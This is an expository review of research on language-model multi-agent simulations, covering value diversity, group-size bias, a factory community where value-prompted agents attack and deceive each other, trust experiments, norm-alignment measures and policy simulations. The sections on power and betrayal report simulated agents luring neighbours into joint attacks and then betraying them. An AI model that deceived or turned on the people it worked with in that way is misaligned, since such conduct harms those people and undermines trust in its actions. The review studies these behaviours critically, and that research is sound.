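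To test whether diversity affects collective decisions, the researchers simulated participatory budgeting, in which agents vote on public spending. The 13 proposed projects included safety cameras, green energy and support for immigrants. Each of five agents chose four projects, and the vote was run 20 times, for 400 votes in all. The researchers compared the least and most diverse sets of five countries, using Claude Opus 4.7 for every agent. The less diverse society concentrated its votes on a few projects, while the more diverse one spread them much more widely. Two other models produced the same pattern.

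Xu and colleagues call this result descriptive rather than causal because the two societies contained different countries. Five similar countries might really want the same few projects, and there were no human votes to compare with the agents' votes. The agents also voted separately, so the case doesn't show what happens when conversation reduces diversity. Having the same five agents vote before and after a discussion would test that directly.

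### Why the number of agents matters

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a shared bias can become more decisive as a group grows. A larger society is therefore not necessarily safer, even though the quirks of individual agents could cancel out. The study used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without consulting each other. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. No agent is told to bring the whole group into agreement, but most groups end up using a single word.

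To simulate thousands of agents cheaply, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then ran the game from those probabilities. In one case, GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African" and had no initial preference. The share of groups that settled on "African" rose with their size:

| Number of agents | Share settling on "African" |
|---|---|
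| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few early coincidences can fill every agent's memory with either of two words when the group is small. These coincidences tend to cancel out in a larger group, but a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories favors the same word at every encounter, so adding agents makes the outcome more predictable but no fairer.

A group can reverse its members' initial preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Agents run by Qwen, Phi, GPT-4o and Llama behaved almost identically at the start, but the Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while the GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Researchers could not have predicted these results by interviewing agents one at a time.

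The outcome became certain at group sizes ranging from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A community of 25, like the one with the factories, could be above or below the threshold. Running the simulation many times would show how much depends on chance, but finding out whether a larger town would behave differently would require changing the number of agents.

Flint and colleagues distinguish this kind of bias from a conflict with human values. Their agents had no value profiles, every agent in a group ran on the same model, and any two agents could meet. Residents with different values might resist a common habit for longer. But residents can also share food partly because their neighbours do. If 25 residents adopt the custom, a researcher should test the same mix of profiles in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 before attributing it to their values.

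## What happens to a simulated society when its members' values change?

Zhang and colleagues built the factory community, called CIVA (Community of Interactive and Value-influenced Agents), to answer this question. In the main experiment, they told all residents to prize a value, or all to reject it, and counted how many were alive on each later day. Some of these changes destroyed the community. The town's rules were also part of the reason, because they determine how much harm one selfish resident can do.

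### A day in the factory community

All 25 residents run on GPT-4o, and every day has four steps:

1. Perceive. Each resident sees its resources, its workplace, its value prompt, nearby residents and factories, and its own notes from the past three days. It writes a private comment on its situation in at most 50 words.
2. Communicate. It can send short messages to residents it can see, and it can answer one of the messages it receives. Nothing requires the messages to be true.
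3. Act. It chooses one main action: keep or change its workplace, pay to explore, pay to bring a new resident into town (who then hands over part of its wages), or do nothing. It can also make a gift, attack someone, or propose that its factory take over another.
4. Update. The factories pay out, and residents cover their daily needs or drop out. Each survivor sums up the day in a short note for its memory.

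A factory's output depends on how many people work there:

output = capacity / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (workers − 6)))

The three factories have a combined capacity of 25 units, or 8.33 each if they are equal. If eight residents work in one of them, it runs at 65 percent of capacity and makes 5.4 units, so each worker gets 0.67. Each uses about one unit a day, so a worker who started with eight units would run out after about 24 days.

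With these settings, an extra worker always raises a factory's output and lowers the pay of everyone in it, so selfish residents have a reason to want fewer colleagues. Mergers help the community as a whole, because a single factory with all 25 units of capacity could feed about 24 residents, though not quite the original 25.

The rule for attacks is harsher. The chance of success depends on the difference in resources:

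chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(attacker's resources − victim's resources)))

When two residents have eight units each, an attack by one on the other has an even chance of succeeding. A successful attacker takes everything the victim owns, and the victim leaves the population. A failed attack has no effect. After one success, the attacker has 16 units and a 99.97 percent chance of beating the next neighbour with eight. A single resident who attacked every day could soon remove almost one neighbour a day, and the others would have little chance of stopping the attacks.

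### Which values keep the community alive

Zhang and colleagues' main measure, nAUP (normalised area under the population curve), is the average share of the starting population that is alive:

nAUP = (1/*T*) × sum over all days of (residents alive that day / residents at the start)

*T* is the number of days, usually 50 or 100. If all 25 residents live for 25 days and then die, a 50-day run scores 0.5. A town that loses half its residents on the first day and none afterwards gets about the same score, so the score doesn't distinguish a late catastrophe from an early loss. The score can also exceed 1, because residents can bring in newcomers.

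Removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly, and emphasising either kept it stable. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low throughout the run. Conformity made almost no difference. Most surprisingly, the community survived better when residents rejected tradition than when they prized it. When they rejected it, the population boomed briefly and then settled.

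Each of these results is an average of three runs, which is enough to detect a collapse but not to estimate how often one would happen. If the true chance of collapse were 37 percent, all three runs would still collapse about one time in twenty. Small differences between values could easily be due to chance. The broad pattern is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues found something similar with another model, Mistral Medium 3. Benevolence also had the same effect in a community of 100.

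The two benevolence prompts also changed GPT-4o by very different amounts, because the model already leans towards benevolence. One raised its PVQ score only from 5.5 to 5.9, while the other lowered it to 1.2. The collapse therefore shows what happens when almost nobody cares about others, which is a much larger change than an ordinary decline in kindness.

Although tradition reduced survival, it made the community more cooperative and more equal. Cooperative acts rose from 0.9 to 1.0 as a share of all acts of cooperation and betrayal. An equality score, on which 1 means that everyone has the same resources, rose from 0.5 to 0.7. In the logs, residents who prized tradition exchanged gifts with old friends and were reluctant to explore or bring in newcomers, which may explain why their town was friendly but small.

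Output per resident rose when Zhang and colleagues emphasised power and fell slightly, from 1.3 to 1.2, when they emphasised benevolence. The rise does not necessarily mean that ruthless towns work harder, because output per resident can also increase when some residents die and the total is divided by a smaller population.

### How many residents have to change?

A community in which everyone rejects benevolence is an extreme case, so Zhang and colleagues also varied value prevalence, the share of residents who receive a given value prompt, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25. Survival dropped abruptly when about 25 percent of residents had benevolence removed, and when about 75 percent had power emphasised. The researchers describe these as tipping points, where a small change in prevalence has a disproportionately large effect.

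The attack rule is one reason to expect a low tipping point, because a few residents who don't care about their neighbours can grow rich enough to defeat everyone else, whatever the majority values. But it is unclear why the community tolerates three times as many residents who prize power, since they attack people too.

The difference may not be real. In an appendix to the same paper, the abrupt change for benevolence comes at around 50 percent, and survival under emphasised power is already close to zero at 50 percent. There were three runs at each level, each starting with only 15 residents. At 25 percent, about four residents would have the prompt. If the program assigned it to each resident at random, the number would usually have varied between two and five from run to run. The levels were also 25 percentage points apart, which makes the exact threshold even less certain. The results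 suggest that survival can change suddenly rather than gradually, but I would not rely on the figures of 25 and 75 percent.

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments that also found tipping points in human conventions, and work in which a committed minority of language-model agents changed the convention of a whole population. However, a convention spreads because people gain from doing what others do. The selfish minority in the factory community doesn't need to convert anyone, since it can take the others' resources and remove them from the town. The two kinds of tipping point may therefore have little in common, even if they look alike on a graph.

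### How close a stable community is to collapse

Two communities with the same population may differ in how well they would survive a disaster. To compare communities on this, Zhang and colleagues started communities of 3 to 33 residents, gave half the residents a value prompt, and estimated the average daily change at each population size.

This change is zero at two population sizes. The larger size is stable, because the population tends to grow when it is slightly below that size and shrink when it is above it. Below the smaller size, the population tends to keep falling. The difference between the two sizes is the number of residents a stable community can lose before it is likely to collapse.

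| Value that half the residents reject | Distance to the point of no return |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 19.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 |
| Power | 11.2 |
| Tradition | 21.4 |

A baseline community would therefore tend to recover from losing 18 residents, whereas losing six could end a community in which half the residents reject benevolence.

Removing power also made the community more fragile, even though emphasising power had kept the population lower. In the logs, residents who rejected power were so opposed to hierarchy that they had little interest in expanding. One of them kept giving a neighbour gifts in the name of equality while noting with sadness that people were still starving. A policy of minimising power in this town might therefore do harm.

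The method treats all communities of the same size as equivalent. But 20 residents with eight units of food each have much better prospects than 20 who are nearly out of food, and averaging the two cases blurs both thresholds. Zhang and colleagues present the distances as descriptive and dependent on the model. The order of the distances is more believable than their exact figures, and it fits the population curves for benevolence and tradition.

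### Power and betrayal

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 read the logs in three-day stretches and count seven kinds of behaviour between residents. Betrayal became more common as more residents prized power (a correlation of 0.87) and less common as more rejected it (−0.87). Deception followed the same pattern. In one log, a resident who prized power invited a neighbour to join an attack on a third resident, then attacked the neighbour instead.

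The definitions help explain some of the other, odder links. Power was also associated with cooperation (0.67), but the model judge counted planning a joint attack as cooperation. Benevolence was associated with flattery of powerful residents (0.79), and one of the published examples is the message "Your strength inspires me. Let's build a supportive alliance." This could be an attempt to win favour or just the way a friendly chatbot talks.

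Zhang and colleagues checked 30 of the judge's three-day stretches by hand and found no errors. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, and the check wouldn't correct for a definition that is too broad. The link between power and betrayal seems reasonably safe because it is strong and reverses when residents reject power. The cooperation scores are harder to interpret, including the near-perfect score for communities that prize tradition. Counting joint attacks separately would help.

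### Did the values do it, or the instructions?

Zhang and colleagues' prompts both describe what an agent cares about and tell it how to behave. The prompt against benevolence includes "You act with indifference toward others' needs, focusing on your own advantage". The standing instructions, in capital letters, forbid the model to act out of character. They also explain that having more resources makes attacks more likely to succeed, and the sample messages include an invitation to join an attack. A model that followed all this literally would attack its neighbours even if it had nothing we would call a value.

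Zhang and colleagues reply that the environment was the same in every condition, so the differences must come from the value prompts. That is right, but it doesn't show which part of a prompt was responsible. A useful comparison would be a prompt that describes only what the resident finds important and not how it acts. If the town still collapsed, the evidence that values caused the collapse would be much stronger.

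Some of the prompts that removed a value also added another. Residents who rejected tradition were told to prefer innovation and progress, and those who rejected security were told to embrace chaos. The population boom without tradition might therefore come from a taste for new things. But that can't be the whole explanation, because emphasising stimulation, which is also a taste for new things, held the population down.

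*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of language-model simulations, argues that telling most agents to be selfish would spoil a study of how people in general share resources, but is legitimate in a study of how selfish agents behave. By that standard, the factory community is a fair test of how GPT-4o agents behave under certain value prompts. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen to a human town whose residents became less benevolent.

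The town's conditions also matter. It starts with slightly more people than it can feed, it has no police or courts, and residents can attack one another without penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions make benevolence more necessary than it would be in a richer or better-governed place. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms weaken the link between benevolence and behaviour in people. If so, a town with no established norms may exaggerate the importance of benevolence.

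*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used a design that could separate the effect of scarcity from that of the agents' dispositions. Its agents harvest a shared resource that grows back, such as fish in a lake, and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. The researchers tested altruistic and selfish starting strategies in both rich and poor environments, and found that models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. The same approach would work in the factory community, where doubling the factories' capacity or penalizing failed attacks would show whether the community still needs benevolence when food is plentiful or violence is risky.

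### Do agents trust those who share their values?

Most residents of the factory community had the same value prompt or none, so the experiment provides little evidence about how residents with different values get along. Sakamoto and colleagues studied this in pairs of agents, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that had adopted assigned values most strongly in their earlier test. Each agent had one of Schwartz's ten values. The two agents exchanged ten messages, either about their hobbies or about what to look for in a house they would share. Each then rated the other from 1 to 5 on three questions about trust. The researchers ran all 55 combinations of values ten times for each topic, in English and in Japanese.

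| The two agents' values | English, housing | English, hobbies | Japanese, housing | Japanese, hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| In the same higher-order group | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| In groups that are not opposed | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| In opposed groups | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In English, trust fell steadily as the agents' values grew further apart. The effect was much weaker in Japanese, and in the conversations about hobbies, agents with opposed values trusted each other slightly more than agents in the row above. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that this reflects a Japanese emphasis on harmony. A more mundane possibility is that the same prompts produced weaker values in Japanese, leaving the agents less to disagree about.

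The English result agrees with much of the research on people, and Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that such simulations are a valid testbed for social theories. I think this goes too far, because a model could give the expected ratings just because it was trained on the many textbooks and novels in which people trust others like themselves. Models can also often tell what a study is about. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six recent models identified the purpose of simulations about cooperation, reciprocity and trust 77 percent of the time from the instructions alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash is older and might do worse, but a questionnaire about trust straight after a conversation is an obvious clue.

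There is also some evidence that models do not simply repeat the textbook finding. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models tended to choose peers whose beliefs were slightly further from their own than human participants did. A model that applied the textbook finding everywhere would presumably have chosen peers with closer beliefs than people did.

Alternatively, agents may treat similarity as information about what the other agent will do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0 to 100 percent. With no assigned values and no conversation, six models always betrayed at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. The models' written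 reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely out of self-interest, since cooperating is the better choice if the other player will decide the same way. The Gemini and Claude models responded to the similarity score even when it was random noise.

If something like this happened in the trust experiment, the ratings would reflect a real mechanism, but perhaps not the one that operates in people. A good test would pair two power-seeking agents. If similarity produces trust, they should trust each other highly. But an agent that would exploit others, and expects its partner to do the same, should be wary. The test would be more convincing if the agents had to hand over resources, since they risk nothing by giving a high rating. It should also use values invented for the study, so that the model's training data couldn't have covered who trusts whom.

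### Do communities with mixed values do better?

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* that a community with mixed values can do well, which we might not expect if agents trust mainly those who share their values. Their agents, all run by Llama-3.1-70B, did not compete for food. They talked in pairs for 25 rounds and then wrote a constitution, with each agent proposing two rules.

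Huang and colleagues tried to make the agents' values more natural than a one-line prompt would. They generated 84 ethical dilemmas, and a person labelled each one with the values at stake. A model then wrote stories about facing these dilemmas, a second model removed the implausible ones, and the agents reflected on the remaining stories to work out what they valued. The resulting profiles contain statements such as "I value authenticity and staying true to myself". Some agents had one main value and others had two neighbouring ones, such as achievement and power.

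The communities had 4, 10 or 30 members. In some, all members belonged to one higher-order group, while others had a balanced mixture or no assigned values. Agents with a single value mostly talked to others like themselves and formed separate clusters, which fits the trust experiment. Agents with two values also formed clusters, but with more links between the clusters. These communities also proposed 20 to 30 percent more high-quality rules.

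The researchers sorted the rules by the political philosopher whose ideas they most resembled. Without assigned values, almost 90 percent were closest to Rousseau, which here means cooperative and based on consensus. With assigned values, that share fell to 80.3 percent, a drop of about six rules in a community of 30, which proposes 60. Another 15.7 percent were closest to Locke, with an emphasis on individual rights and fair procedures. Agents who valued power or security were more inclined towards Hobbes, who stressed order and hierarchy. The values had an effect, but most agents still wrote the kind of rule the model writes without them.

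Huang and colleagues also combined depth of conversation, quality of rules and resilience into an overall score. Communities without assigned values scored lowest, those whose members all had similar values scored higher, and balanced communities scored highest. The comparison between balanced and similar-valued communities is more useful, because the agents without assigned values also weren't given the dilemmas and stories. They may have made small talk simply because their prompts gave them less to discuss.

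It is less clear where diversity stops helping. Growing from 4 to 10 agents improved the score more than growing from 10 to 30, and Huang and colleagues say that the benefits level off beyond roughly 30. But they tested no communities larger than 30, so they could not have observed this. They also say in the abstract that extreme diversity makes communities unstable, but they describe no community in the results where that happened, and the most diverse communities had the best scores.

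The communities may also have been less diverse than their labels suggest. When Xu and colleagues tried all 11,628 ways of choosing five cultures from 19, even the most diverse set of agents scored only between 29 and 36, depending on the model, well below the human score of 44. Huang and colleagues' results therefore compare very little diversity with somewhat more. It is still unknown whether a community as divided as a real country would also write better rules.

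The agents also did not have to live under their constitutions, so a rule about honesty could improve a community's score as soon as an agent proposed it, even if nobody would have obeyed it later.

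## How is a proposed norm or policy tested in such a society?

The basic method, which is older than language models, is to compare the same society with and without the norm. A researcher scores the states that each version reaches by a value such as equality or security, and the difference between the scores measures the norm's effect.

Suppose that three residents earn 10, 20 and 60, and a researcher wants to know whether a tax would make them more equal. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same income:

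Gini = sum of the income gaps between all pairs / (number of people × total income)

The gaps are 10, 40 and 50, so the coefficient is 100 / (3 × 90), or 0.370. A 20 percent tax raises 18, and each resident receives an equal share of 6. They end up with 14, 22 and 54, and the coefficient falls to 0.296.

Now suppose the richest resident's profile puts power first, and the resident hides half its income. The tax raises only 12, the residents end up with 12, 20 and 58, and the coefficient falls only to 0.341. Because of one resident's values, the same rule lowers the coefficient by only 40 percent as much as before. A norm's score therefore depends on the population in which it is tested.

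Hiding income can also distort the measurement. A researcher who counted only declared income would find residents with 12, 20 and 28 and calculate a coefficient of 0.178, so the tax would look more successful than when everyone paid. In a simulation, the researcher can avoid this mistake because the program records what each resident owns.

### Turning a value into a score

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, gave this kind of comparison a general definition. They describe a society as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. For each agent and each value, a number between −1 and 1 expresses how much the agent prefers the next state to the present one. A norm changes where the actions lead. Its alignment with the value is the average preference over all the steps the society could take under the norm:

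alignment = sum of preferences over all steps of all paths / total number of steps

A path is a sequence of steps, and the tax example has only one. If we define the preference for equality as the fall in the Gini coefficient, the tax has an alignment of 0.074 when everyone pays and 0.030 when the richest resident cheats. Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's gives their relative alignment, which shows which norm serves the value better. Here the alternative is no tax, which has an alignment of zero because nothing changes.

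Most societies have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues propose sampling them at random. Their formula weights every path equally, as if residents were as likely to hide their income as to declare it. They acknowledge that this is a simplification and suggest giving unlikely paths less weight. Simulating the agents' decisions does this automatically, since few runs will contain cheating if residents seldom want to cheat. The agents' values therefore affect a norm's score by making some paths more common than others.

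Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, adapted the measure to AI systems in general. They average the preferences within each path and then average the paths, which can change the result a good deal. Suppose one path ends after a single disastrous step, with a preference of −1, and another has nine steps in which nothing changes, each with a preference of 0. Pooling all ten steps gives −0.1, but averaging the two paths gives −0.5. If a community sometimes collapses early, the choice of formula could determine whether a norm looks slightly or very harmful.

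In Barez and Torr's example of a self-driving car, a rule to drive fast when conditions are safe has an alignment with safety of about −0.22. The formula measures change, so a rule to always drive slowly scores zero even though the car stays safe throughout. Likewise, a norm that keeps a good society good scores zero, and its benefit shows only in comparison with an alternative under which things get worse. Barez and Torr note that the formalism still lacks empirical validation.

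Averaging changes can also hide temporary harm. If the preference for a step is the difference between two states' scores, gains and losses along a path cancel out, leaving only the difference between the first and last scores. A town that starves for a month and then recovers gets the same alignment as one that never went hungry over the same period. Sierra and colleagues mention that a measure could also account for how much the preferences fluctuate, which would help distinguish the two towns.

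The preferences also differ from agent to agent, and the richest resident may well think the tax makes things worse. Researchers can average over agents and values to get a single number, but then one resident's gain can cancel another's loss, and whether it should is a moral question that averaging doesn't answer.

### Searching for the best rule

A program that can score a norm can also search for the norm with the highest score. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, did this in a simulated society that collects and redistributes taxes. The researcher first chooses the variables that describe the society and writes norms with adjustable settings, such as a tax rate. The researcher then defines what the value means in that context, since equality might mean an even distribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of chores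 at home. Finally, an optimisation program searches for the settings that align best with the value.

Montes and Sierra assumed perfect enforcement in this example so that they wouldn't have to model the agents' decisions. That assumption is reasonable for an online platform that can make a forbidden action impossible. But it also means that no resident can hide income, so the best tax in the model may work poorly in a society where people can evade it. Their method does allow for agents who make more complicated decisions.

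They also examined how the norms in a system work together, using the Shapley value, which divides credit among members of a team. It averages what each norm adds across every order in which the norms could be introduced. In the tax example, the system has two norms, one that collects 20 percent and one that shares out the money. Collecting the tax without sharing it leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, because everyone loses the same proportion. The sharing norm also has no effect if no tax is collected. Whichever norm comes second therefore adds the entire improvement of 0.074, so each gets half the credit, 0.037.

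Another of their measures, compatibility, is how well norms chosen for one value serve other values. This matters because a search for norms that serve a single value can find rules that nobody would want. In *The AI Economist* (2020), a simulated planner sets tax rates to maximize equality multiplied by productivity. Equality is 1 minus a version of the Gini coefficient that reaches 1 when one person owns everything. If productivity is total income, our three residents score 40 without the tax and 50 with it.

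Suppose the tax discourages the richest resident, who then earns 40 instead of 60. Equality rises from 0.56 to 0.66, so a search for equality alone would select this outcome. The combined score falls from 50 to 46 because total income is lower. Multiplying the two goals is a value judgement, and somebody who cared mainly about the poorest resident would choose a different formula.

### Agents with both values and norms

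The tax example takes the residents' behaviour as given, but a test needs some account of why agents obey. Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared several such accounts with data on human behaviour. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people reject offers as high as 40 percent of the money.

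The researchers built four populations. The first contained selfish agents that learned from experience. In the second, each agent weighed wealth against fairness, and caring more about one meant caring less about the other. Agents in the third did whatever they perceived as normal, and the fourth mixed value-driven agents with norm-driven ones. In the experiments on people, proposers in the first round demanded 56 percent of the money on average, and responders accepted 81 percent of proposals. The mixed population fell within the margin of error of the human averages more often than the other three did, but it did not reproduce the small changes in people's responses over repeated rounds.

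Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values are the static part of an agent's behaviour and norms are the dynamic part. This suggests that a test of a proposed norm needs agents with both, because agents driven only by values would ignore a new custom, while agents driven only by norms would adopt any custom that seemed common enough, however harmful.

The same separation appears in proposals to use simulations for public policy. Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019), in *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, distinguish the values a policy is meant to promote from the values of the people living under it. Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, give the example of a city trying to reduce household water use. The city could charge heavy users more, subsidise water-saving appliances or run a campaign. Each simulated household has a value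 profile, possibly based on Schwartz's list, and details such as income. A household acts only when it has the opportunity, the means and the motivation, so one that cares about saving water may still be unable to afford a water-saving toilet.

Noriega and Plaza would judge the policy by its effectiveness, adequacy and acceptance. Effectiveness is how far it achieves the agreed goals, such as a 15 percent cut in water use over five years. Adequacy covers its side effects, and acceptance is how well it fits the values of those affected. In the tax example, the Gini coefficient measures only effectiveness. When a resident hides half its income, that is also a sign of poor acceptance, and a researcher who reported only the coefficient would miss the reason for the disappointing result.

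Their paper describes a method but doesn't report a simulation. The case for the method is that policies have many interacting effects that are hard to work out by reasoning alone, and that a simulation forces people to state their assumptions. However, someone still has to specify how a household with a given profile reacts to a subsidy, and an error there will affect all three scores.

### What language models add

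Rule-based agents can respond to a norm only in ways the researcher has programmed, so they can't hide income unless the researcher thought to include that option. A language-model agent can read a rule in ordinary language and may respond in ways the researcher never considered. In the factory community, for example, a rule requires residents with more than five units to give one to a hungry neighbour. A resident might leave two units with a friend every evening to stay within the limit. Others might argue that the rule punishes hard work, or ask for an exception for people saving up to bring in a newcomer.

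Stating rules in plain language also creates a problem that older simulations didn't have. A rule in an agent's prompt is an instruction to a model trained to follow instructions, so the agent may obey only for that reason. It would be better to put the rule in the agent's surroundings, for example as an announcement from other residents, and to give the agent values that might lead it to refuse.

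Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, show how much the wording of rules can matter when they are in the prompt. Six agents run by GPT-OSS-120B, in two teams of three, collect wood, stone and gems for building projects. They have 40 turns. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has contributed least, which gives agents a reason to sabotage their rivals. The researchers scored each society as follows, counting negative results as zero:

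stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

One study tested three constitutions written in advance, then had a language model revise the rules over 30 rounds, keeping versions that scored well. Each result is the average of ten runs.

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage opponents and hoard resources | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
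| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by the search | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The last big improvement in the search came from a rule to deposit resources before doing anything else. Agents told to be helpful, harmless and honest spent 62.2 percent of their actions on communication, apparently when they should have been working, compared with 0.9 percent under the winning constitution.

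The Overseer removes four of the six agents whatever happens, so survival can't exceed a third and stability can't exceed 0.6. The winning constitution came close to that limit, which makes the result more impressive. But survival was the same under every constitution except the violent one, so the ranking depended mostly on productivity, and the winning rules resemble efficient work instructions more than norms for people who disagree.

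The choice of weights also depends on a judgment about what matters. Someone who gave conflict more than about 2.3 times the weight of productivity would rank the helpful, harmless and honest constitution above the one Claude wrote. The top-ranked constitution would stay first under any positive weights because it is best or joint best on all three parts. This is a much stronger result than a high total, and other studies with combined scores could easily check for it.

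Kumar and colleagues gave their agents no individual value profiles, so it is unclear whether the winning rules would survive if two of the six agents cared about power and looked for ways to benefit from everyone else's reliable deposits.

### Does a rule work in every population?

The common-resource study by Gupta and colleagues, in which agents fish in a shared lake and can pay to punish one another, comes closest to combining a rule with different kinds of agents. At the end of every round, the agents propose rules in plain language and vote. The program announces the winning rule to everybody, and the agents themselves judge whether others have broken it. The fish that remain reproduce between rounds:

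next stock = fish left + growth rate × fish left × (1 − fish left / capacity)

If 50 fish are left in a lake with room for 100, the next round begins with 65 fish at the "rich" growth rate of 0.6 and 55 at the "harsh" rate of 0.2. Nobody tells the agents the growth formula, so they have to learn from experience how much they can safely catch.

Gupta and colleagues tested selfish, mixed and altruistic societies with seven language models, running each combination ten times for up to 50 rounds. Altruistic agents start with a belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with a belief in catching as much as possible while fish are plentiful. A society counted as surviving until the fish ran out or the first agent starved.

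The mix of starting beliefs accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in survival time in either environment, while the choice of language model accounted for 6 percent in the harsh environment and 28 percent in the rich one. Beliefs mattered more for some models than for others. In the harsh environment, altruistic societies lasted longer if they ran on the larger models, while societies of smaller models collapsed early whatever their beliefs. In the rich environment, selfish societies of smaller models did better, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved.

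To see what the shared rule contributed, the researchers switched off voting, learning from successful neighbours, or both, in three of the models. Societies lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither, 17.6 with only social learning, and 27.1 with only voting. The average over all versions seems to have been 21.0, which would put the version with both at about 23, so a shared rule apparently helped more on its own than combined with social learning. Selfish societies with only voting lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that selfish agents who can see their neighbours' results may copy whoever is winning in the short term.

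This is good evidence that agreeing on a rule can help even selfish agents, but weaker evidence about any particular rule, because the agents wrote their own rules, which differed between societies. The benefit also depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o societies lasted 16.7 rounds, about half the average of 32.3 for the other two models.

The evidence on punishment comes from a separate set of rule-based agents. When the researchers disabled punishment in round 15, cooperation collapsed faster. In the comparisons using language-model agents, they removed voting and social learning but left punishment in place, so the results don't show whether those societies needed punishment.

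Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, also gave agents different dispositions, but they varied the community's role models and not its rules. In their "Valley Tribe", seven followers run by GPT-4o try to stay alive for 30 days. They can gather food, rest, share, form alliances, exploit resources or rob. Each follower has a moral type, which may be selfish or one of three cooperative kinds. At the end of the day, it reads a digest of what everyone did and updates its beliefs about which actions are good. The researchers turn four of those beliefs into a score from −4 to 4:

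score = value of alliances + value of sharing − value of exploiting − value of robbing

With a consistently kind role model, Elder Yuri, the average score rose within ten days. Exploitation and robbery fell by about 65 percent between the first five days and the last five. In another version, Yuri turned selfish on day 15. Scores dropped sharply among both cooperative and selfish followers, but the cooperative followers then recovered while the selfish ones kept getting worse. Adding a rival role model, Warlord Korg, left both groups less cooperative than they were with Yuri alone.

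Agents reacted differently to Yuri's betrayal, which is a good reason to test norms on more than one kind of agent. If a community had contained only cooperative followers, a researcher would have concluded that its customs could survive a corrupt leader. However, each experiment had only three runs. All four main games also included an agent whom the others treated as a role model, so the 65 percent fall isn't evidence of what would have happened without one. Yuri began with 396 health points and the followers with 24, so it's unclear whether they imitated him because he was kind or because he was thriving.

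### How do agents react to a policy?

*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProSim, a simulation for studying public policies. Its 104 agents have ages, incomes and other details drawn from population statistics, as well as psychological traits including empathy and a tendency towards altruism. They rate, on a seven-point scale, how willing they are to help, donate, volunteer, cooperate, share information and recycle.

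The researchers then added one of four policies to the prompt: a moral appeal, a regulation with penalties, information about what others do, or an economic incentive. Regulation raised willingness most consistently. Incentives worked well on the 104 people who answered the same questions but had mixed effects on the agents. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 became more willing in all six situations, and their willingness rose less than the people's did. A city that relied on these agents would probably underestimate how well paying people to recycle works.

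This happened even though GPT-4o's answers had been close to people's when there was no policy. Its average willingness was 4.13, compared with 4.23 for people, and its averages for the six situations correlated with theirs at 0.96. A model that matches people's ordinary behaviour may therefore not match their response to a change, which is what a policy test has to predict.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether agents care about fairness. Each agent saw a split of $30 between two other players and could give up part of a $10 reward to take away the first player's earnings. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 punished unfair splits and left fair ones alone, much as people did, though they punished very unfair splits more often than people. DeepSeek-V3 kept punishing almost regardless of how much it had to give up. In a simulated town, such agents might enforce a norm even when real neighbours would find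 the sacrifice too great.

The last experiment tested unequal policies. When only some agents got recognition for the same good deed, willingness to help fell by 25 to 32 percent. When the deed was a heavier burden for some agents than for others, willingness fell by 19 to 23 percent. A fifth of the agents were then given an unfair burden, and agents could see some of their neighbours' choices over 30 rounds. By the tenth round, most agents, including many the policy had not directly affected, reported more unfairness, and willingness to help declined across the network.

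That result shows why a norm test should involve a society and not just a survey of separate agents. But in every round the agents had to rate how unfairly they were being treated, and the question may have made them attend to unfairness. Running the simulation without the question would show how much of the decline depended on it. The experiment also did not compare the agents with humans, and it measured only what the agents said they would do.

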